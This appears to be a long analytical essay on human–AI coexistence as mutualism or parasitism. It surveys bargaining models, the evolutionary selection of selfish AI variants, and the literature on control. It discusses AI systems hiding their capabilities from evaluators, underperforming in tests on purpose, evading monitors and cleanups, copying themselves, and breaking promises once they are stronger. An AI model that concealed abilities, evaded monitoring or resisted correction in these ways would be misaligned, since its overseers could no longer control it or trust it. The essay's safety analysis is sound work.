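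American wild horses had no leverage, but the law protected them. People used to be free to shoot them or sell them for pet food. A 1971 act made the federal government responsible for the herds on its land in the West. Kilby describes how the government removed animals to prevent overgrazing and gave lifelong care to those that nobody would adopt. By 2005, it was spending about $20 million a year on horses and burros in holding facilities. A law passed in December 2004 allowed their unrestricted sale to save the cost of lifelong care. The horses' protection depended on people who could change their minds, and those people weakened it when it became expensive.

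The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts and own property. An AI that could keep what it earned would have a reason to keep trading with people instead of attacking them. Suppose an AI expects to operate for 30 years and could seize property worth 100. Trading with humans for 5 a year would earn it 150, so it does better to trade. If trade earned it only 1 a year, the total would be 30, and the same rights would not give it enough reason to leave the property alone.

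Rights therefore help most while AI still needs something that people sell. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal could still be valuable in the years before such AIs exist, and it would give machines with interests some protection against exploitation by humans.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) argues for "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions make sure that each side benefits the other and that people can reverse what goes wrong. In the paper's simulations, too little governance can let one side dominate, and too much can stifle development. The stabilizing effect of governance is built into the equations, so the simulations cannot show that real institutions would have that effect. They also leave open who would enforce the rules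 against a much stronger party.

### How much an AI would have to care

When θ is 1 and humans can no longer seriously harm the AI's interests, only the AI's care for humans (α) can keep them above their old payoff.

To leave humans the share x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of its own goal, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. In return, humans get b_H, their payoff before AI, to which it gives a weight of α. The AI is better off leaving them that share than taking everything only if

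αb_H > (1 − α)κx_h

Rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

Here b_H is about 0.632. If x_h is 0.2 and κ is 10, α must be at least 0.76, which means the AI must weight a unit of human payoff about three times as heavily as a unit of its own output. If κ is 1,000, it must weight human payoff more than 300 times as heavily.

This minimum applies under any bargaining rule. An AI with all the bargaining power would need to care somewhat more, because it would choose the share it liked best instead of settling for an acceptable one.

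| Capability κ | Minimum α when human productivity stays the same | α needed if the AI also has all the bargaining power | Minimum α when human productivity grows as fast as κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

The exact values mean little because they depend on the units used to measure human welfare and AI output. More importantly, α keeps getting closer to 1 in the first two cases, whatever the units.

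The last column illustrates an important objection, that growth will let humans live on a much smaller share of resources. If human productivity rises from 5 to 500 while κ rises from 10 to 1,000, humans need only 0.2% of resources to match their old payoff. The AI gives up the same amount of its goal as before, so it needs no more alignment than it did at the start. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that the amount humans need can fall forever, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. Growth also doesn't help if α is 0, because an AI that cares nothing for humans loses by leaving them even 0.2%.

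The result also depends on the AI having a goal that can always use more resources. An AI that wanted to prove a fixed list of theorems might have all the resources it could use long before it needed anyone's farmland. Mohseni's parameter tests included cases where the AI was very independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do humans a lot of harm. In those cases, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment must be nearly perfect is about which kind of goal future machines will have.

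An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Developers can train it on something they can measure, such as how satisfied people say they are, and it may learn to care about that measure instead of people's welfare. If only a tenth of what it cares about reflects how people fare, an AI with a nominal α of 0.97 bargains like one with an α of 0.76. In the example above, an α of 0.76 would no longer be enough at κ = 100.

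Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, is less worried. He argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI wanted nothing humans have, the end of mutualism would leave people no worse off than before AI and would not lead to parasitism. He also agrees that an AI with a limited goal would give up little by providing for people who want only food, housing and other things to consume.

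People who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy. Let c again be the weight they give to control, ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g the value of what the AI stands to lose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving people control costs the AI ρg of its goal and gives them c. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave control with them only if

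α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

If c is 0.5 and g is 1, α must be at least 0.17 when the chance of correction is 10%, and at least 0.67 when correction is certain. Capability does not appear in the formula, so the requirement does not rise toward 1 as the AI improves. But it stays above zero as long as people would sometimes use their control and the AI has something to lose. Better oversight raises the requirement, because the AI's goal is at greater risk when people are more likely to use their control.

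The formula assumes that no amount of comfort makes up for losing all control. It also treats correction as a loss to the AI, which it need not be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine would defer to people if its only objective were to satisfy their preferences and it was unsure what those were. Correction would help such a machine meet its objective, but developers would have to solve most of the alignment problem before they could build one.

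### Using leverage while it lasts

Mohseni recommends six things that people should do while AI still depends on them:

- Track how much of the labor, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans, as well as how capable it is.
- Preserve the ability to impose costs on AI if an agreement fails.
- Find ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because later negotiations would reflect its greater power.
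- Do not make capability the only reason for halting an AI, since even an aligned one might then hide what it can do.
- Make the expected penalty for a misaligned AI at least as large as the share of resources that an aligned one leaves to humans, and choose monitors from outside the group they monitor.
- When deciding who should control computing, ask who will benefit from that control as well as whether it is safe.

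The first of these is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the model, and it would require little. Preserving the ability to penalize the stronger side is harder. An off switch is easiest to protect if only a few people can reach it, but those people would then have leverage that everyone else lacks. Spreading control widely would protect more people from being left out but make it harder to agree on when to use the switch.

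## Whether a good relationship stays good

Fair terms can get worse without anyone breaking an agreement. Machines that treat people well may lose ground to machines that don't, much as one strain of bacteria replaces another. Or the machines may keep the same character but grow so strong that the old terms no longer suit them. Biologists know more about the first process, because they can watch it happen to bacteria in a laboratory within weeks.

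### How a virus spreads and how much harm it does

A virus or bacterium can pass from a host to its offspring (vertical transmission), as *Wolbachia* does in wasps, or between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission), as influenza does. A partner that passes only to offspring dies out if its host has none, so selection favors variants that do the host little harm or help it. A partner that can move to new hosts may spread more by exploiting its current host, even if the host dies.

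Suppose a bacterium with a mild virus leaves 8 descendants a day, all infected, while a bacterium with a harsh virus leaves only 4. If the viruses can pass only to offspring, the mild one spreads faster. Now suppose the mild virus also infects 1 new cell a day, and the harsh one, which makes many more copies of itself, infects 10. The harsh virus now gains 14 infected cells a day and the mild one gains 9.

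In 1991 the biologists James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested this prediction with f1, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. An infected cell survives and keeps dividing, though more slowly, while it releases new viruses. When the viruses could multiply only when infected cells divided, variants that slowed their hosts less became more common relative to more harmful ones. They lost this advantage when the viruses could also infect new cells.

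Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, made the virus f1 alternate between the two routes of transmission. Viruses that went longer between chances to infect new hosts evolved to do less harm, but they also made fewer copies of themselves.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, reports that outside the laboratory, almost every parasite that passes to offspring can also spread between hosts. Theory predicts that having both routes still reduces harm, even when infection is the more common one. As the parasite spreads, fewer uninfected hosts remain, so passing to the host's offspring matters more. If new infections in the example fell by nine-tenths, the harsh virus would gain 5 infected cells a day and the mild one 8.1.

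The rule has exceptions, as the title of *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* suggests. Some strains of *Wolbachia* pass from mother to offspring and still spread by spoiling the matings of uninfected females. The environment matters too. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) reports that the virus M13 was a mutualist in small laboratory wells, where infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones.

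Enemies can also become partners if they have to travel together. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes an experiment by Bull and Joel Sachs in which f1 and another virus, IKe, had to share hosts. At first, this harmed both. After 50 rounds, f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself as before, and IKe 1,000 times as many. The two sets of genes were often packed in a single viral shell, so neither could spread without the other.

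### Machines that spread from user to user

Most AI systems spread more like an infection. A company offers the same model to millions of people, and it can lose one customer and gain another. An arrangement closer to vertical transmission is possible. A cooperative might run an AI that only its members used and that would stop running if they could no longer pay for it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines children receiving copies of their parents' AI.

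A crowded market won't necessarily make AI products less harmful, even though the reasoning about scarce hosts suggests it should. Once nearly everyone has an assistant, a company can grow only by doing more business with its existing customers, but it can keep them without benefiting them. A lonely person who has lost skills can go on paying for a subscription for years. The reasoning applies better to bacterial hosts, because a bacterium has to be fairly healthy to divide.

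In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. It described users who had come to believe earlier that year that they had awakened a hidden personality in a chatbot, most often GPT-4o. Some of them then posted text that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, or campaigned for AI rights on the persona's behalf. Lopez called such personas parasitic because they seemed to use people to spread.

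Lopez found her cases by reading public posts, mostly on Reddit. This method finds users who spread a persona and misses those who kept theirs private, so it cannot show how common the personas were or how many spread. It also cannot show that the users were worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. Lopez thought that mental illness and heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis made people more susceptible, and either could explain some of the harm.

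It is also unclear what the parasite would be. Raymond Douglas's later essay *Persona Parasitology* distinguishes the persona a user talks to from the pattern that people copy. A persona might sound kind and sincere while the text that produces it spreads in ways that harm users, as a chain letter can. There may also have been no selection. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites Séb Krier's observation that a model goes along with whatever story it is given, so someone who looks for an awakened machine may find one.

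To show that the personas were evolving, a researcher would have to follow many versions of the text and find that some became more common because they were better at getting users to repost them.

### Why selection might favor selfish machines

Selection could also act on AI systems that run companies or armies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favor systems that put their own spread ahead of human interests. He calls these systems selfish whether or not they intend anything. His biological examples include a liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and the fluke can mature inside the animal.

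In Hendrycks's account, selfish AIs can arise without anyone wanting them. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it sometimes earns more, and other companies copy it. An AI deeply involved in a company's daily operations also tends to outlast one that is easy to remove. Because an AI could copy and modify itself in minutes, Hendrycks thinks selection could change AI far faster than it changes animals.

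Competition doesn't always reward selfishness. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer partly because it worked better for users. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI spread, but points out that seeming useful helps too. Which matters more depends on whether customers can tell the difference. In the study of conversations with Claude, users gave higher ratings to conversations that were more likely to distort their judgement, so customers' choices may be a weak safeguard.

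Hendrycks mostly doubts that the causes of cooperation among animals and people would lead machines to cooperate with humans. People return favors partly because they expect more favors later, but humans might have little to offer a far more capable AI. He compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens.

Animals also help their relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Selection favors this help when

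relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Two identical copies of a model have a relatedness of 1, so selection favors help between them whenever it benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. The relatedness between a model and a human is about 0, so kin selection does not favor helping humans. Hendrycks notes that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows.

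He also doesn't expect competition between groups to help. For it to help, a group of AIs and humans would have to do better than a group of AIs alone, and he compares the mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers.

This resembles the limit on exchange in Mohseni's model. While AI depends heavily on people, a variant that drives them away harms itself, so selection can favor fair dealing. Once AI depends little on people (θ close to 1), this pressure toward fair dealing disappears. Selection may also replace an AI that cares about people with one that doesn't, a problem that doesn't arise in a bargain between two fixed parties.

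Hendrycks thinks people can resist these pressures by rewarding better behavior in training, giving each AI something like a conscience, and setting up institutions in which cooperative AIs restrain selfish ones. He considers each measure flawed but expects a combination to work better than any one alone. He adds that unchecked evolution could also be bad for the AIs, since it might lock them into endless conflict.

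### Whether people breed AI or it evolves in the wild

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI might soon evolve in the wild, though they do not say it already does. Their paper, published in April 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, concerns systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. The danger depends largely on whether humans control which systems reproduce. Humans have this control in the paper's breeder scenarios but not in its ecosystem scenarios.

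Developers already breed AI when they generate many versions of a prompt or a model, test them and keep the best. Ecosystem scenarios, in which programs compete without humans choosing among them, exist mainly in closed experiments. Boudry describes one called Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites, and others into parasites on those parasites.

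Control may also be hard to keep. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it. Suppose a cleanup deletes 99.9% of a million rogue copies of an AI. If the remaining thousand survived by luck, the next cleanup will work as well as the first. If they survived because they were better at hiding, and their copies inherit that ability, the next cleanup will be much less effective. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics in the same way.

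Developers select AI for intelligence, which could also help it deceive people and escape. Livestock breeders have not had this problem, since breeding a cow for more milk does not make her better at escaping. An AI would not need to be more intelligent than humans to manipulate them. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects and has no intelligence at all. Müller and colleagues recommend central and complete human control of AI reproduction. They would also treat model variants as genetic material and change what developers select for, so that deception gives an AI no advantage.

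In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argued that people breed AI much as they bred dogs. According to their abstract, which Quillette reprints, evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. If companies and customers want obedient machines, even ruthless competition may produce them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

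Boudry answered Müller and colleagues at length in his essay about the brooms, and more briefly in a July 2026 commentary in the same journal. Müller and colleagues give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and builds on versions that do well in tests. They see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans chose the programming tests that determine which versions survive.

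Müller and colleagues also point out that many models are free to download, so thousands of people decide which ones to copy, and some will prefer models that hold users' attention or attack computers. Boudry answers that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that a model bred for attacks serves the attacker's goals. He may be right that this isn't blind selection, but the victims would still be worse off, even if the threat came from the model's owner rather than from a model no one controls.

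Boudry points out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence that a more intelligent general-purpose agent would not escape control, because a chess program plans only moves on a board, while a general-purpose agent may be able to plan ways to get around the people supervising it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders also relied on what they could see, since they knew nothing of genetics. But a dog could not work out that a breeder was assessing it and change its behaviour in response. Mohseni notes that researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately in tests of their abilities.

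The dispute is partly about how soon the danger could arise. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests in which an older Anthropic model, Opus 4, succeeded 6% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time when it copied another developer's model. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such copying did not result from evolution, but say it could allow an ecosystem to form. For selection to begin, the copies would also have to survive outside the laboratory, differ from each other and pass on their differences.

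In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for this. They would assess both a model and the whole system of agents around it. The measurements below would help decide between the two views.

| What to measure | Result expected if people are breeding AI | Result expected if AI is evolving in the wild |
| --- | --- | --- |
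| Who makes new copies | Developers and customers | The copies themselves, without permission |
| How copies come to differ | People change them | Changes arise without people and pass to later copies |
| Which variants spread | Those that people prefer | Those that are hardest to find or remove |
| Deception in tests that developers did not train for | Falls with each release | Stays level or rises |
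| Effect of a cleanup | The copies disappear | The survivors resist the next cleanup better |

Boudry is probably right about the present, since neither side claims that AI already evolves in the wild. But as AI gets better at copying itself, it becomes less certain that he will stay right for long.

The two sides also agree on a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But Boudry objects to the precautionary principle, which Müller and colleagues invoke, because giving up a technology can also lead to deaths. His examples include the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. Complete control of AI reproduction would have drawbacks too, since it is hard to combine with models that anyone can download and change.

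If some AIs escaped, Boudry expects an arms race like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting the wild ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite needs its host, while an AI that could manage without people would be more like a competitor for land and energy. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that people would have help those animals lacked, because wild AIs would have to compete with tame ones too. Even so, an arms race without a winner could leave people permanently poorer, which would be parasitism if the wild AIs gained from it.

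Breeding is also less reassuring if machines have welfare. A machine bred never to complain would be easier to exploit, and its owners would find it easier to believe that nothing was wrong.

### When selfish variants take over

Tame AIs could keep selfish ones rare if they caught enough of them and the penalty was large enough. Mohseni works out how much is enough when AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share x_a of resources and keep 1 − x_a. Selfish variants leave humans nothing, but monitors detect each one with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. On average, a selfish variant keeps 1 − σq, so it spreads if

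1 − σq > 1 − x_a, or σq < x_a

Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to humans and keep 80%, while selfish variants leave nothing but lose 80% of their resources if monitors detect them. If monitors detect half of the selfish variants, selfish variants lose 40% on average and keep 60%, so they die out. If monitors detect only a fifth, selfish variants lose 16% on average and keep 84%, so they spread from the start.

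The more resources the aligned variants leave to humans, the more protection they need. For the same penalty to work, monitors would have to detect more than 62.5% of selfish variants if the aligned variants left humans half of all resources, but only more than 6.25% if they left humans 5%.

The situation is less stable if the monitors are AIs from the same population, as they would be if cooperative AIs had to restrain selfish ones. Mohseni assumes that selfish monitors detect nobody, so detection falls to q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the initial rate and z is the fraction of the population that is selfish. The tipping point is

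z† = 1 − x_a/(σq₀) = 1 − 0.2/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5

When a tenth of the population is selfish, monitors detect 45% of selfish variants, which keep 0.64 on average and decline. When half is selfish, monitors detect only 25%, and selfish and unselfish variants both keep 0.8. When 60% is selfish, selfish variants keep 0.84 and eventually take over. The monitoring can therefore seem to work for years and then fail because of one large influx of selfish variants.

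Soybeans avoid this problem because the plant, rather than other bacteria, penalizes the idle ones. Humans monitoring machines would also be outsiders, but they might detect less as the machines became more capable. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth V to such an AI and evaluators catch concealment with probability η, the AI benefits from hiding its ability whenever the burden of hiding is less than (1 − η)V. With V at 10 and η at 0.7, it benefits if the burden is less than 3. This applies to aligned AIs too, so people could not treat concealment as proof of selfishness.

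One caring AI among several would not be enough to protect people indefinitely. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One gives humans half of its income and grows by 5% a year, while the other keeps everything and grows by 10%. Humans begin with a quarter of the total income, but have less than a fifth after nine years and about 4% after fifty. The caring AI could give more to make up the difference, but then it would grow even more slowly. Mohseni proves more generally that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the pre-AI standard or below.

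Selection can also end mutualism earlier. In one simulation by Mohseni, AIs moved from heavy dependence on humans to full independence, and 80% of them started with an alignment of at least 0.99. The average human payoff fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way through the transition without selection, but only 29% of the way through with fast selection. The timing depends on the numbers he chose.

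All of this assumes that a variant spreads faster when it keeps more resources. Today's models spread because companies and customers choose them, so generosity toward people may help a model spread. Mohseni counts developers retiring a model or customers leaving it as sanctions, so his condition can also cover this kind of breeding, in which people choose which models spread. His assumption would be more realistic if AIs owned resources and paid for their own copies.

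### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Terms can also get worse without selection, even when there is only one AI and its values stay the same. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries. A rising power may promise its neighbor good terms, but it has no reason to keep the promise once it is strong enough to demand terms that are better for itself. The neighbor can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

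Mohseni applies this to the choice between halting AI development and continuing. In the earlier example, halting gave people a payoff of about 0.95, and they would need 30% of resources to do as well if they continued. Suppose the AI promises them 40%. Their payoff would be 0.98, and the AI, now fifty times as capable, would have the other 60%. Both sides would be better off than if people halted.

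But the AI might later have nearly all the bargaining power and no need for people. Unless it was almost perfectly aligned, it would then gain by breaking the promise. People would lose 80% of their pre-AI payoff if no agreement held, which would leave them with about 0.13. If they expect this, they will halt at 0.95, and both sides will miss out on an arrangement they would have preferred.

A moderate amount of care can make such halts more common. Mohseni varied how independent the AI would become in this example and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI cared nothing for people, they halted in 65% of cases even though a better deal for both sides was possible. When its alignment was 0.8, they did so in 86% of cases. The more caring AI gave people a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose by continuing. These halts disappeared only when alignment was close to 1.

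Humans can also break their promises. While humans are stronger than machines, a developer can promise to preserve a model or treat it well and later decide that this costs too much. Americans did something similar when they weakened the protection they had given wild horses.

If the AI could bind itself to later terms, people would halt only when no available deal was better for both sides. The binding might be a limit built into the AI, or hardware that stops working without human approval. It would have to hold against an AI that might one day be clever enough to get around it, and people could not fully test it on an AI that strong until one existed. They could try it on weaker systems first, and stop if one of those got around it.

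## Judging scenarios in which humans and machines stay separate

Writers who imagine humans living beside far more capable machines rarely answer all six questions, and they often assume the answers that matter most. In a novel, for example, the machines may be kind only because the novelist made them kind. Such a novel can illustrate what treating people well would involve, but it isn't evidence that real machines would do so.

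### Living on what machines produce

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to match human reasoning in the 2030s and then to take over all work. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes what would follow as a long, comfortable retirement for the whole human race. Wages would disappear, but shareholders would still get dividends. Moravec thought the majority without shares would outvote the minority with them, tax the robot industries and pay everyone a pension. Governments would gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth. He also mentions James Albus, who worked on automation for the US government and proposed giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

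Humans would keep control partly because robots could not vote. Humans would also write laws into the software of the robot companies, which by then would have no human staff. Each company would have powerful systems for making plans and much simpler ones for judging which outcomes were desirable. The judging systems might contain all of corporate law, including human rights, and people would adjust them until the companies followed the spirit of the law. If a company went rogue anyway, "police" clauses would lead the others to act against it together.

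People would gain enormous resources, but their autonomy would be less secure. Companies would compete for customers by building ever better models of human psychology, and Moravec expected them to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters' power to tax would also be limited, because companies would leave any community that taxed too heavily.

Whether the owners are parasites depends on whether the robots have interests, as with Vinge's willing slave. Moravec sees little wrong with keeping "very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because people could build robots that enjoy it. His examples from nature are worker insects and mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young.

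Those examples leave out that a worker ant spreads her own genes by helping her relatives. A robot that serves humans is more like a worker in the nest of a slave-making ant. These ants raid the nests of other species and carry off the pupae, and the workers that emerge look after the raiders' young as if they were at home. Biologists call the raiders parasites even though the workers are willing. The comparison isn't exact, because the stolen ants would otherwise have worked for their own colony, whereas the robots would not otherwise exist. A better test for the robots is whether their lives meet a minimum standard.

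A 2011 post on Econlib predicts that humans will be rich because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots will have to live on their wages. The post sums this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economists Julian Simon, who thought that growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought that they keep people poor. If owners can copy robots cheaply, competition could push a robot's wage down to the cost of running it. The post adds that robots without mental states would envy their owners no more than a toaster does. But if robots do have mental states, humans would be living in luxury on the work of minds at subsistence, and it would be hard to deny that the relationship was parasitic.

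Ownership explains why the machines' income goes to humans, but it doesn't show that the humans aren't parasites, since slave owners had legal title too. Past contribution is a better answer, because a pensioner who paid into a fund is not a parasite, and humans will have built the first machines. But whether the machines ever finish repaying that contribution depends on the interest rate. Suppose people put work worth 100 into the machines and then take out 5 a year. If the unpaid balance earns 3% interest, the machines clear the debt in about 31 years. If it earns 5%, each payment covers only the interest, and the debt lasts forever. Someone would have to choose the rate, and most of the people drawing the pension would have been born too late to contribute anything. Even a large contribution may not entitle humans to everything the machines earn, since parents give their children a great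 deal without acquiring a right to all their earnings.

Moravec's favorite example of a society that lives without much work is the Gulf states. He praises them for sharing their oil wealth widely among citizens, and compares the foreign workers paid for with oil money to total automation. Many of those workers have had few rights and little freedom to change employers. The comparison is reassuring about the citizens, but much less so about those who do the work.

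Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last everywhere. Companies would move dangerous research into space, and some would fail, leaving divisions that no voter supervised and that could rewrite their own laws. Elon University's archive of predictions quotes him calling the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In *The Age of Robots* he expects fast-growing beings in space to consume slower neighbors, perhaps including humans who stay too long on Earth. His remedy is to extend the police clauses into a planetary defense, but he expects the space frontier to develop faster than the taxed companies that would have to provide that defense.

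If machines have no interests, Moravec's scenario is a fairly generous plan for sharing wealth among humans. If they do have interests, it can count as mutualism when they live well, though they have no vote, and it becomes parasitism by humans when they live badly. If their built-in laws fail, the machines could become the parasites.

### Machines as parents

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton rejected the hope that people could keep much more intelligent machines submissive. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted he did not know how. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

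Mohseni calls this kind of relationship a care mutualism, meaning that it benefits both sides but would stop doing so if the AI did not care about humans. Hinton also gave a reason to think the care would last. A mother who could turn off her maternal instinct would not want to, because she does not want her baby to die. This is a good argument about a single AI that already cares and can choose what to become, but it does not rule out selection for AIs that devote no resources to humans.

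Kin selection, which helps explain a mother's care, could not explain an AI's, but care can cross species. Farmers raise guard dogs among lambs, and the dogs later defend the flock from wolves, but the farmer may still send the sheep to slaughter. Someone judging an AI nurse that was devoted to its patients would likewise need to know who built it and for what purpose.

The comparison with a mother also fails as the baby grows. Parents usually prepare children to manage without them, but humans would never catch up with a far more capable AI. A parent whose child never grows up starts to resemble the keeper of an animal. The main difference is that the keeper also controls breeding, as Mohseni noted of domestic animals. Good parents make most decisions for their children for some years, but they don't choose their children's partners.

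Machines could domesticate humans without forcing anyone to do anything. Suppose they run housing, matchmaking and childcare, and people who follow their advice find it slightly easier to have children. Breeders estimate the effect of such selection with a simple equation:

change per generation = heritability × how far the parents differ from the average

Heritability here is the share of the variation between people that comes from genes passed on to children. If it is 0.3 for compliance, and the parents are 0.2 standard deviations more compliant than average, the next generation will be 0.06 standard deviations more compliant. After ten generations of this, the change would be 0.6 standard deviations, and the average person would be more compliant than about 73% of people were at the start, but nobody along the way would have had a clear moment to object. These numbers are invented, and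 cultural change could be much faster.

Pets are a harder case than livestock because many owners love them for their own sake. Owners still have them neutered, and breeders have given pugs faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. So affection is not enough to distinguish a parent from a keeper. Better tests would be whether people can refuse the machines' help, whether they make their own decisions about having children, and whether they become more or less capable under the machines' care.

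The Culture, a civilization imagined by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks in novels published between 1987 and 2012, does fairly well on all of these. Its humanlike people and machines live without money or material want. AIs called Minds run its spaceships and the artificial worlds where most of its people live. People can alter their own bodies and decide when to have children. They can also leave, and when the Culture went to war, a large faction that opposed the war broke away. Minds punish other Minds for bad behavior. In *Excession*, most of them shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission.

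Banks also wrote about what can go wrong. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights the Culture because he thinks its machines have taken over from living things. In *The Player of Games*, a machine blackmails a famous game player into a mission whose real purpose he does not know. People in the Culture are free in most of their daily life, but they are unlikely to notice if a Mind manipulates them.

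The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels don't need people for any practical purpose. The relationship is mutualism if the Minds enjoy having people around, and commensalism if they would be just as happy alone, in which case humans benefit as an orchid does from the branch it grows on. As the author, Banks could decide which was true, and he could also decide that the Minds would stay friendly for thousands of years. The novels are useful for judging real proposals mostly because of the protections they give people in addition to the machines' kindness, especially the freedom to leave. Hinton's comparison of humans and AI to a baby and its mother lacks that freedom, because a baby cannot leave its mother and survive.

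### Machines that need the living Earth

The English scientist James Lovelock offered a reason for peace between humans and machines that does not depend on kindness. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), written with Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that electronic beings would soon design themselves and think about 10,000 times as fast as people. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no human parts.

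Lovelock argued that the Sun is slowly getting hotter, and that plants, algae and other organisms cool the planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air. He thought that a planet much hotter than about 50°C would be as hostile to electronic life as to animals. His cyborgs would therefore want to keep the Earth cool, and would need living things to do it. He expected this shared need to prevent a war between humans and machines.

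Machines that needed a cool planet would need forests, soils and ocean algae, but there is no obvious reason they would need people. If humans disappeared, their emissions would stop and forests would grow back over farmland. A machine that wanted only a cooler Earth would therefore have good reason to protect algae and some reason to want fewer humans.

Lovelock's cyborgs would need people as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the equipment, but that dependence on human work may end. Their need for other living things to keep the Earth cool could end too, if they found it easier to put mirrors in orbit or reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The Sun brightens by only about 1% in 100 million years, so machines would have no urgent reason to respond to its warming. They might also leave Earth. Moravec thought space would suit them well, since sunlight is plentiful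 there and a vacuum doesn't harm electronics.

Lovelock suggested that cyborgs would see people much as people see plants. An hour's conversation would feel like 14 months to a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. He found the comparison hopeful because people love gardens, but people also clear forests and pull up plants they don't want.

He did not promise that the peace would be permanent either. He expected carbon-based life to die out eventually and doubted that the cyborgs would grieve for it. His scenario is best classed as commensalism for humans, who would benefit from a climate that machines maintained for their own reasons. This classification holds only while machines stay on Earth, rely on living things to cool it, and have no better use for the land that feeds people. If machines took that land, they would harm humans even if they looked after the rest of nature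 very well.

### Coexisting with a superintelligence that nobody controls

The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa starts from the assumption that control will fail. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) sets out a research field with three premises:

- A superintelligence beyond human control will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and people will find it hard to stop.
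- Any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and the hardware that runs it.
- Within those limits, people should try to survive and adapt while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

Yamakawa accepts that the first premise could be wrong. People might halt development or find a way to control a superintelligence, and then nobody would need the research. He recommends the research as preparation in case everything else fails.

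The proposed research has three parts. The first is to study what a superintelligence would want, for example by simulating societies of AI agents and watching what values emerge. This part also includes estimating when humans would become unnecessary to such a society. The second is to influence the superintelligence, perhaps through an intermediary AI that resembles a human brain and is easier to understand. The third is to help people adapt, which could mean finding purposes other than work, spreading power among many communities, or settling in space.

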